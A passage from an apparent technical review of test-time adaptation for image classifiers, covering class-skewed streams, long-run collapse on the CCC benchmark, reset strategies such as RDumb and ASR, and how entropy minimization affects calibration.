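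Jang and Chung's method, DART, corrects the errors that new statistics cause. They noticed that these errors follow a pattern. Images from common classes end up in similar classes, such as airplanes in ships or cats in dogs, and the pattern is much the same for different corruptions. Before deployment, they train a small network on labeled training batches with random class proportions. For each batch it produces a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, which change the class scores $f(x)$ to

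$$f(x)W+b$$

One input to this small network is the average prediction over the batch, which is not enough to detect a severe skew. As one class became more dominant, the average first moved away from equal proportions but then moved back because the individual predictions had become uncertain. DART therefore also uses a measure of how confident the predictions are.

On CIFAR-10-C with a lasting class ratio of 100 to 1, DART raised the accuracy of new statistics from 67.0% to 85.1%, almost exactly the accuracy on balanced classes. It was much less successful on ImageNet-C when one class at a time dominated the stream. In the table, the last column is for a variant for large numbers of classes, which corrects only batches that appear severely skewed:

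| Share of the dominant class | Source statistics | New statistics | New statistics with DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (balanced) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 50% | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| 83% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| 99.8% | 18.1% | 3.4% | 8.2% |

At the two highest shares, not adapting at all works better. DART can reverse systematic confusions between classes, but it cannot restore differences between images that the earlier layers have removed. ROID has the same limit. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes how it also corrects predictions using the class proportions it estimates from each batch. On class-ordered CIFAR-10-C, Tomar and colleagues measured an error of 73.4% for ROID with new statistics and 15.3% for ROID with UnMix-TNS layers.

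Jiang and colleagues recently made the streams harder by combining mixed corruptions with class order. Their method, FIND, remained stable, but the accuracy of DeYO, an entropy-based method, dropped below 20% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 28.6% for the unadapted network. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examined which class proportions a correction should assume when the training data were imbalanced. The training proportions worked best when the test stream was roughly balanced, but equal proportions worked best when the stream kept the training imbalance, so an operator would need to know which case applies.

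Methods that push predictions toward equal class proportions face a similar difficulty when the class mix shifts lastingly. In November 2026, *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* introduced an ImageNet-C stream in which only 50 of the 1,000 classes appear. The stream repeats five times, and the assumption of equal proportions is equally wrong in every pass.

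## Test streams that change over time

The corruption in a test stream can change abruptly, as when a car's camera enters a dark tunnel, or gradually, as when fog thickens over an hour. Such changes cause two separate problems for an adapting network. Normalization statistics averaged over past images lag behind the current corruption, so for a while the network corrects for the wrong one. Entropy minimization can also accumulate errors in the parameters it updates, because each update relies on predictions that earlier updates have already altered. The lag disappears once the corruption stops changing, but the accumulated errors can keep growing.

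### The lag of a running average

Suppose fog has moved a channel's mean to 2, and a running average has settled at that value. The car enters a tunnel, and the mean of the new images drops to −1. If the running average gives each new batch a weight of 0.05, its value after $k$ batches is

$$-1+3\,(0.95)^k$$

| Batches since the change | Running average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
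| 1 | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 45 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 90 | −0.97 | 0.03 |

If the source mean is 0, the source statistics are off by only 1, so the running average is worse than no adaptation for the first 21 batches. The running average also lags when the change is gradual, staying 0.19 behind if the true mean moves by 0.01 per batch.

A larger weight shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier. If batches are independent, a running average with weight $\alpha$ has $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of a single batch mean. A weight of 0.05 therefore gives an estimate as precise as the average of 39 batches, while a weight of 0.5 gives one as precise as the average of three.

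Statistics recomputed on each batch do not lag. The first batch entirely from the tunnel has a mean of about −1, whatever came before it. Only a batch that spans the change has the wrong statistics, because it mixes two corruptions.

### Updates that carry errors forward

Tent also recomputes the statistics for each batch, but its affine parameters depend on every earlier update. After $t$ steps, a scale parameter is

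$$\gamma_t=\gamma_0-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial\gamma}$$

where $H_i$ is the mean entropy of batch $i$. Nothing in this sum fades with time, so a harmful update remains until later ones happen to cancel it.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* shows the difference with street scenes. A network trained on clear images labeled the same sequence of fog, night, rain and snow images ten times. With BN statistics recomputed from the test images, the overlap between predicted and true areas on fog was 62.3% in both the first and the last round, because the results did not depend on earlier images. Tent's overlap fell between those rounds from 69.0% to 61.8% on fog and from 40.2% to 29.8% at night. The recomputed statistics were not useful here, since the unadapted network reached 69.1% on fog and had only one BN layer.

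On CIFAR-100-C, the same researchers ran through the 15 corruptions at the highest severity without resetting the network. A selection of the error rates, in the order of the stream, shows how Tent's early lead turned into collapse. CoTTA, in the last column, is the method they proposed:

| Position and corruption | Source statistics | New statistics | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 42.1% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
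| 4, defocus blur | 29.3% | 27.6% | 37.9% | 26.9% |
| 8, snow | 39.5% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 32.8% |
| 12, contrast | 55.1% | 30.3% | 82.3% | 26.9% |
| 15, JPEG compression | 41.2% | 41.2% | 90.4% | 33.5% |

By the fourth corruption, Tent was already worse than no adaptation. The damage was milder on CIFAR-10-C, where Tent's error was 18.6% with the original parameters restored at each change of corruption and 20.7% without these resets. Using new statistics alone gave 20.4%, so Tent's whole advantage came from the resets, which require knowing when the corruption changes.

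Tent also did poorly when the stream changed gradually. When the severity of each CIFAR-10-C corruption rose and fell step by step, Tent's error was 30.7%, compared with 24.8% for the unadapted network and 13.7% for new statistics. This stream includes mild images, which are easier to classify, but it is also longer, so errors have more time to accumulate.

### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and restored weights

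CoTTA (continual test-time adaptation) keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, one bad update to the student changes the teacher by only a thousandth as much. If the original network's confidence on an image is low, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image. The teacher supplies the final predictions.

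CoTTA updates all the weights, including the convolution filters. To keep the student from drifting too far, it restores a random 1% of the weights to their original values after every step. After 100 steps, it has restored about 63% of the weights at least once.

On the CIFAR-10-C stream, the averaged teacher reduced the error from Tent's 20.7% to 18.3%. Averaging over altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and restoring weights reduced it to 16.2%. Restoration lowered the error on the first corruption only from 24.5% to 24.3%, but lowered it on the twelfth from 13.6% to 10.6%, as one would expect if it mainly removes accumulated errors. However, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* counts teacher–student designs among the memory-intensive approaches, and the altered copies add many more passes through the network.

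### RoTTA: changing corruptions and related images

In CoTTA's CIFAR tests, the images within each corruption arrived in random class order. In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li argue that in practice the surroundings change and consecutive images are related, as when a car on a highway films mostly other vehicles. They therefore changed the corruption along the stream and grouped images of the same class.

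Their method, RoTTA, combines three parts:

- A running average with a weight of 0.05 replaces the statistics of the current batch.
- A memory of 64 past images, balanced by predicted class, supplies the images for the running average and the updates.
- A student learns from an averaged teacher, and older images in the memory count less.

Like the memory in NOTE, RoTTA's memory protects against runs of one class, but it also has to discard images from earlier corruptions. When it needs space, it compares images by the score

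$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}}+\frac{H}{\ln C}$$

where $A$ is an image's age, $H$ the entropy of its prediction and $C$ the number of classes. Old and uncertain images have high scores and leave first. An image's weight in the update also falls with age, from 0.50 for a new image to 0.27 at age 64 and 0.05 at age 192.

With batches of 64 at the highest severity, the error rates were:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
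|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| New statistics | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| Tent | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| CoTTA | 83.2% | 52.2% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |

New batch statistics and CoTTA fail here because single batches contain too few classes, not because errors accumulate. NOTE's failure on CIFAR-100-C does look like accumulation, since its error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose to 75.4% when Yuan and colleagues replaced its running average with batch statistics, and to 78.2% when they kept the average but replaced the teacher with plain entropy minimization. RoTTA therefore needed protection against both problems, although these streams were only 150,000 images long.

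### The Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing streams were too short to show whether a method remains stable. The longest common test on ImageNet joined the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. Corruptions changed abruptly, and some were much harder than others, so accuracy fluctuated even without adaptation, which made a slow decline hard to see.

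Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image. Each has a severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 levels. The construction has four stages:

1. The researchers applied every combination of two corruptions and two severities to 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs and measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. With 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 combinations of severities, this took about 463 million classifications.
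2. For each pair, a program finds a path from the first corruption alone to the second alone. Every step either weakens the first or strengthens the second by 0.25.
3. The program chooses the path along which the unadapted accuracy stays closest to a target of 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard).
4. At each step, it draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation photographs, crops and flips them at random, and applies the two corruptions. When the first corruption is gone, the program starts a new path from the second to a third.

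On CCC-Medium, a path from one corruption to the next has about 34 steps on average, or about 68,000 images at 2,000 images per step. The benchmark has 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of corruptions. Each run contains 7.5 million images, so each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs appears about 150 times per run, but with new crops and under many combinations of corruptions.

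CCC tests how methods cope with change over time, but even at its fastest speed, 1,000 consecutive images share the same two corruptions and severities. That is enough to fill 15 batches of 64, so the images in nearly every batch are corrupted in the same way. These batches also still contain a random mix of classes.

### What happened over 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues tested eight published methods on a ResNet-50 and counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted network. ETA is EATA without the penalty on parameter changes. The accuracies for a selection of methods were:

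| Method | 750,000-image stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Every method that updates parameters, except EATA, ended less accurate than the unadapted network on at least one level of CCC. This included CoTTA and ETA, which had appeared stable on the shorter stream. Re-estimating only the normalization statistics was also more accurate than the unadapted network throughout. It was much less accurate than EATA, but it does not update parameters and so could not degrade them.

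CoTTA's result may be somewhat too low, because Press and colleagues restored 0.1% of the weights per step, while *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* gives 1%. They also changed EATA by estimating which parameters matter from the first 2,000 images of the stream rather than from clean images.

The researchers' own method, RDumb, runs ETA and restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, without trying to detect changes. They chose the interval using the four held-out corruptions, where accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. The exact interval mattered little because ETA learns quickly and declines slowly. It reached its best accuracy on each held-out corruption after about 200 steps, so accuracy stayed close to its peak for most of each 1,000-step cycle.

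With a ResNet-50 on CCC, RDumb beat EATA by 0.9 to 3.5 points. The gap was much larger with a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, where RDumb reached 50.2% and EATA fell to 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%. Resetting does not guarantee an improvement, since a network can lose accuracy within 1,000 steps and a reset only limits how long the loss lasts. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the unadapted network's 9.3%.

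### Why entropy minimization first helps and later harms

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues link Tent's gains to tighter clusters of features and its later losses to the drift of those clusters away from the training images. To measure both changes, they followed a ResNet-50 through 50,000 steps of Tent on three collections of corrupted images. They looked at the features just before the final classification, restricting the analysis to 16 broad classes. Two measurements describe what happened:

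- The silhouette score compares how close an image is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. It rises as clusters become tighter and better separated.
- The shift distance is the average distance between the centers of these clusters and the class centers of clean images, after matching each cluster to one class.

The silhouette score increased in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling, so tighter clusters alone do not indicate success. The shift distance barely changed while accuracy rose, so the final layer, trained on clean images, could still assign the clusters to the right classes. The distance grew once accuracy began to fall, and during that decline the changes in distance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.79.

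These correlations do not explain what pushes the clusters away. The *RDumb* paper illustrates one possible mechanism with a small model that has two classes, two features, a BN layer and a linear classifier. Tent adjusts only the BN layer's two scales. The corruption adds noise mostly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes. Accuracy improved at first whether the noise variance in the perpendicular direction was 4 or 25, but it stayed high at 4 and collapsed at 25.

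Entropy falls when predictions move away from the decision boundary. At first, increasing the weight on the direction that separates the classes lowers entropy. But if images vary more along the noisy direction than along this one, putting weight on the noisy direction can make predictions even more confident, although it is unrelated to the class. The objective does not distinguish between these two ways of lowering entropy.

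The model also predicts that the scales keep growing. Press and colleagues found this growth in a ResNet-50 on CCC-Medium, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. An operator who watches for large parameters would therefore notice the problem too late.

### Why a short stream can show no collapse

A short test may end while entropy minimization is still helping. Even after performance begins to decline, the average over the stream can look good because it includes the early gains. No method collapsed on the 256-batch stream in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, but that stream is only slightly longer than the 200 steps in which ETA reached its peak.

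An averaged teacher delays the decline further. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write out its weights after $n$ steps:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher},n}=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{n-i}\theta_{\text{student},i}$$

After $n$ steps, the original weights $\theta_0$ make up a share $\beta^n$ of the teacher. One pass through the usual 75,000-image ImageNet-C sequence takes about 1,170 steps with batches of 64, so with $\beta=0.999$ that share is still 31% after one pass, but only 0.3% after five. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their errors on to the next student.

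Sójka and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping only the loss that makes a student agree with its teacher. They compared an averaged teacher with one whose weights never change, and repeated the same sequence 20 times. The student's accuracies were:

| Teacher | One pass | 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
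| Fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

After one pass, the averaged and fixed teachers looked almost equally good. With CoTTA and $\beta=0.9999$, the averaged teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 passes but much worse over 100, so even a 20-pass test would have missed this slower failure.

A fixed teacher prevents most collapses, but its advantage over simpler methods is doubtful. With batches of 64, replacing only the normalization statistics gave 27.3% accuracy on CCC. Sójka and colleagues gave fixed teachers to CoTTA, RoTTA and two other methods, and all four scored lower, between 16.3% and 26.3%. In the same test, EATA reached 36.3% and RDumb 37.0%. Fixing the teacher stopped errors from accumulating, but it also removed much of the benefit of updating the parameters.

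Batch size and the kind of stream, as well as the number of images, affect when collapse appears. CoTTA reached 52.8% over 20 passes of ImageNet-C with batches of 64, the best score in the comparison, but only 3.8% with batches of 10. Batches of 10 give noisier statistics and more than six times as many updates. CoTTA also fell to 8.3% on CCC with batches of 64, so repeating one sequence does not test the same thing as a long stream of new combinations.

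Results can also differ on small images. Press and colleagues ran Tent on repeated CIFAR-10-C corruptions for 100 million images without a collapse, while Sójka and colleagues measured only 20.1% accuracy for Tent after 20 passes, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network. Differences in learning rate or batch size may explain the conflict. Regardless, a stable result on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence that a method will be stable elsewhere.

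### Choosing when and which layers to reset

A fixed reset schedule can discard useful updates or leave a failing network in use until the next reset. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (March 2026), Lim, Hwang and Lee compared average accuracy on CCC-Hard in the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the network then took an average of 214 batches to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

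Their method, adaptive and selective reset (ASR), looks for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. For each batch it averages the class scores over the images, converts them to probabilities $\hat p_c$ and computes

$$\mathcal{C}=\sum_c \hat p_c\ln\hat p_c$$

With 1,000 classes, $\mathcal{C}$ is −6.9 if all classes have equal probability and 0 if one class has all of it. ASR resets when $\mathcal{C}$ rises above its own running average. It restores layers starting from the output end, and it restores more of them the further $\mathcal{C}$ exceeds the average. This order is based on earlier findings that wrong labels damage the last layers first. ASR also pulls parameters that mattered for earlier corruptions back toward their past averages, which recovers some of what a reset erases.

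The researchers added fixed resets and ASR to ETA and to ROID, which continually blends the original weights into the adapted ones. The accuracies on CCC with a ResNet-50 were:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
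| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

ASR gains about two points of accuracy over fixed resets on the easier levels and about seven on CCC-Hard. The 44% improvement the paper reports for CCC-Hard is relative, from 15.4% to 22.2%. ASR's resets are also gentler. When a reset lowered accuracy, the average loss was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each corruption lasted on CCC-Hard, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

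Both when ASR resets and which layers it resets seem to matter. In one CCC-Hard setting, ROID with full ASR reached 21.4%, compared with 16.0% when every reset covered all layers and 17.2% when resets followed a fixed schedule. That schedule reset every 20,000 steps, so the test does not show how well ASR's other parts would work with a better fixed interval. The researchers chose ASR's settings on a held-out part of CCC-Hard, the level with the largest gains. ASR took 0.20 seconds per batch, while ROID took 0.125 with or without fixed resets.

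ReservoirTTA, which keeps separate models for different kinds of images, outperformed ASR on the two easier CCC levels when both methods were built on EATA. In the same experiments, EATA scored 0.8% on CCC-Hard, below the unadapted network's 1.3%, which weakens the earlier case for treating EATA as an exception.

Two other studies from 2026 use different warning signs. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when the entropy of its predictions is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its recent average. On streams of one million CCC-Medium images, this method reached 44.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. Most of the gain came on the fastest-changing streams, where accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%. On the slowest, it rose from 44.7% to 45.2%. Moving all the parameters only part of the way back to their original values gave just 41.7%. This is consistent with ASR's success with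 partial resets, because ASR fully restores the layers it selects and leaves the others unchanged.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEGA, a method that adapts to one image at a time. SEGA erases 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the entropy changes. It resets the network when a running average of this sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far, and it skips updates on the least sensitive fifth of the images. With a vision transformer, SEGA had an error of 37.1% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the lowest among the methods compared. The stream had only 75,000 images, but because SEGA updates on single images, it can take about 60,000 steps, roughly half as many as a full CCC run with batches of 64.

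## Effects on calibration

An operator without labels cannot measure a classifier's accuracy and has to rely on its confidence. On corrupted images, recomputing the normalization statistics usually brings confidence closer to accuracy. Entropy minimization raises confidence by design, and in several tests confidence rose faster than accuracy.

### How new statistics affect confidence

Nado and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the new batch normalization statistics returning activations to the range seen in training. Outside that range, nothing ensures that the model's confidence is sensible. The further corruption moved a ResNet-20's activations, the worse its Brier score became.

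Returning activations to their normal range would not by itself guarantee good calibration, because they could still fall where the network is confident and wrong. Nado and colleagues infer that the activations tend to fall where predictions are uncertain, partly because Brier scores are lower. This is weak evidence, since the Brier score also improves when accuracy rises. Nado and colleagues also measured the confidence of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C directly. With new batch statistics, its confidence fell slightly, and its predictions at a given confidence level were more often right. They suggest that confidence stays below its level on clean images because the relations between features still differ from those in training.

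Test-time batch normalization (BN) can be compared to temperature scaling. It divides each channel by $\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}$, so the batch variance acts as a temperature that needs no labels and changes with every batch. For example, class scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a clean image give a confidence of 67%. If a corruption doubles the spread of the activations and the scores become 4, 2 and 0, confidence rises to 87%. Normalizing with the corrupted batch's statistics would divide the activations by twice as much and restore the original scores.

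Batch normalization (BN) adaptation is only loosely comparable to temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number, so it never changes the predicted class. BN subtracts a separate mean and uses a separate divisor in each channel, which does change predictions. Nado and colleagues found that test-batch statistics outperformed temperature scaling with source statistics, and they concluded that the adaptive temperature helps. But test-batch statistics also re-center the channels and raise accuracy, so this result does not isolate the effect of the divisor.

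A more direct test was to raise $\epsilon$, which increases every divisor. Calibration improved noticeably, but accuracy collapsed once $\epsilon$ exceeded about 100 times its default. This may be because $\epsilon$ affects channels unevenly. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 shrinks the output of a channel with variance 0.01 by 68%, but shrinks the output of one with variance 1 by only 5%.

### Calibration error on corrupted images

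Burns and Steinhardt measured ECE on five test sets, again computing the statistics both from the test images and from augmented copies. The table gives ECE as a percentage, and its last two columns show accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the network's average confidence if the network is overconfident in every bin, and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

| Test set | ECE, source statistics | ECE, new statistics | ECE, augmented images | Confidence, source statistics | Confidence, new statistics |
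|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 21.5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 30.9 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 73.8% | 71.2% |

On the corruption benchmarks, ECE seems to have improved mainly because accuracy rose closer to the models' confidence, which changed little. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, accuracy rose by 11.3 points and ECE fell by 10.2 points. The estimates of confidence after adaptation are probably somewhat high, since Nado and colleagues found that confidence on ImageNet-C fell slightly. On Stylized ImageNet, accuracy rose by only 3.1 points, so most of the 18-point improvement in ECE must have come from lower confidence.

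A change that raises accuracy can also worsen expected calibration error (ECE). Computing the batch normalization statistics from augmented images made ECE slightly worse on all five test sets, including the three where it raised accuracy.

New statistics do not improve calibration in every network. Nado and colleagues found that they worsened both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C for an EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student, a method that uses 300 million additional images. They suspect that the extra images already included patterns similar to the corruptions, making the source statistics more useful than those of a small test batch.

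### Lower accuracy with better ECE

Nado and colleagues found that new statistics improved a ResNet-50's ECE on ImageNetV2, whose photographs have no distortion in common, but worsened its accuracy and Brier score. They also tested an ensemble of ten networks. The table gives Brier scores summed over the 1,000 classes, whereas the paper divides that sum by 1,000.

| Model | Statistics | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
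|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Source | 62.02% | 0.514 | 0.085 |
| Single network | New | 58.32% | 0.547 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble | Source | 65.50% | 0.464 | 0.020 |
| Ensemble | New | 62.08% | 0.502 | 0.026 |

If the single network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell by 5.7 points, from about 70.5% to 64.8%. Its accuracy fell by 3.7 points, so in that case the gap between the two shrank by two points even though the network made more mistakes.

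A simple case with two classes shows how the Brier score can get worse at the same time. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction the same confidence:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| After | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.42 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are less useful. The Brier score reflects this because it depends on accuracy and squares the calibration error, so a moderate error adds little. On ImageNetV2, a uniform gap of 0.085 between confidence and accuracy would add about 0.007 to the Brier score through the predicted class, and a gap of 0.065 would add about 0.004. Counting the other classes might double these amounts. The smaller gap could therefore lower the score by perhaps 0.006, but the score rose by 0.033.

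ECE alone thus cannot show whether accuracy rose to match confidence or confidence fell to match a lower accuracy, nor does it measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. In another test by Nado and colleagues, a network with instance normalization had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10-C than one with new BN statistics, but notably lower accuracy.

On ImageNet-A, a more extreme case, adapting the batch normalization statistics lowered a DenseNet-121's ECE from 0.407 to 0.290, although its accuracy stayed below 2%. Its Brier score improved from 1.252 to 1.148, almost entirely because the network was less confident in its mistakes. Giving all 1,000 classes equal probability would have scored 0.999, better than the network did before or after adaptation.

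The ensemble's ECE rose slightly on ImageNetV2. Averaging ten networks already lowers confidence, so a further reduction may have made the ensemble underconfident. Burns and Steinhardt found a smaller change for a single network, with ECE falling from 10.6% to 10.3% while accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The test set has only 10,000 images, so an ECE difference this small may be due to chance.

### Why entropy minimization causes overconfidence

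The entropy of a prediction does not depend on the correct label. It falls when the network becomes more confident, whether or not the predicted class is right. Suppose an update changes the probabilities for an image from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Brier score if the first class is correct | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Brier score if the second class is correct | 1.14 | 1.68 |
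| Expected Brier score if the original probabilities were accurate | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Entropy minimization makes the network more confident about an image even if its original probabilities were accurate and it should remain uncertain. The network can stay calibrated only if accuracy rises as much as confidence. Tent raises accuracy on many corruptions, so measurements are needed to tell which rises more.

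Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, measured calibration while Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The calibration error rose steadily during adaptation and ended at three times its initial value. The corruption never changed, so a changing stream cannot explain the increase.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, compared several methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, using a ResNet-50 with BN. They reset Tent before each corruption. SAR, CoTTA, EATA and their own method, EATA-C, adapted to all 15 corruptions in a row without a reset, starting with Gaussian noise and ending with JPEG compression. ECE is again a percentage:

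| Method | Average accuracy | Average ECE | ECE on Gaussian noise | ECE on JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 17.9% | 12.6 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| New statistics | 33.7% | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| SAR | 44.0% | 10.3 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| CoTTA | 38.8% | 29.3 | 3.6 | 35.9 |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

Adding entropy minimization (Tent) to new batch normalization statistics raised accuracy by more than nine points but tripled the average ECE. On Gaussian noise, accuracy with new statistics alone was 15.8%, and average confidence must have been within 1.1 points of that. Tent's accuracy was 28.0%. If Tent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 40%, so confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

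The effect varied between corruptions. Tent's ECE reached 21.9% on reduced contrast, compared with 7.6% for new statistics, but was slightly lower than with new statistics on fog, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. New statistics may have left the network somewhat underconfident on these four corruptions, in which case higher confidence would have helped.

CoTTA's ECE was 3.6% on the first corruption but rose to 27.8% by the fourth and stayed above that. On JPEG compression, CoTTA was still slightly more accurate than new statistics (43.1% versus 42.0%), but its ECE was more than seven times as high. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed this failure. CoTTA trains its student to match a teacher instead of minimizing entropy directly, so avoiding the entropy objective does not by itself prevent overconfidence.

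Tent was reset and EATA was not, so EATA's high average ECE is not evidence that filtering out uncertain images worsens calibration. The comparison is fairer on Gaussian noise, where both methods started from the original parameters. EATA's ECE there was 10.5% and Tent's was 11.7%, so filtering helped only slightly.

### EATA-C: agreement with part of the network

EATA-C keeps EATA's filter and its penalty on changes to important parameters, but replaces the main objective. For each selected image, it compares the full network's prediction with that of a smaller network, which it obtains by randomly skipping some of the blocks of layers. Two terms guide the update:

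- A consistency term pulls the smaller network's probabilities toward a mixture of both predictions. If the full network is uncertain, its target is uncertain too, so this term does not require higher confidence.
- An entropy term depends on whether the two networks predict the same class. If they agree, the update lowers the smaller network's entropy. If they disagree, it raises the entropy, because the disagreement suggests that the image lies near a decision boundary.

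The smaller network shares its affine parameters with the full one, so the updates change both.

Tan and colleagues tested the two terms separately on a vision transformer, resetting the model before each corruption. The entropy term alone roughly halved Tent's calibration error, with an ECE of 4.1% compared with 8.8%, at about the same accuracy (53.4% compared with 53.9%). The consistency term alone reached 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3%, so it provided nearly all the improvement in accuracy.

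On the ResNet-50, EATA-C reduced EATA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 60% and was slightly more accurate. Its ECE was still about twice that of updating only the batch normalization statistics, but its accuracy was almost 16 percentage points higher.

The benefit is smaller on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The unadapted ResNet-50 had an ECE of 17.7%. New statistics lowered it to 13.4%, but Tent brought it back up to 17.8%. EATA-C had an ECE of 13.3%, about the same as new statistics, and raised accuracy from 40.4% to 47.1%.

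Tan and colleagues used networks trained with randomly skipped blocks, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. They also tested a mixture of 15 corruptions but reported only accuracy for that test.

### COME: an option to remain uncertain

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, change the quantity whose entropy the network minimizes. COME (Conservatively Minimizing Entropy) adds an extra outcome to the $K$ classes that represents not knowing the answer. From the raw class scores $f_k$ it computes a belief $b_k$ for each class and an uncertainty $u$:

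$$S=\sum_k e^{f_k}, \qquad b_k=\frac{e^{f_k}-1}{S}, \qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

The beliefs and the uncertainty $u$ add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.27. COME minimizes the entropy of these four numbers, so an update can also lower the entropy by increasing $u$.

A pretrained network usually assigns much more to its top class than to $u$, so this objective alone would still tend to increase the network's confidence. COME therefore also removes the part of the gradient that would change the length of the score vector. The remaining gradient can change the relative sizes of the scores, but it does not favor scaling them all up together. This blocks one of the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues described for Tent.

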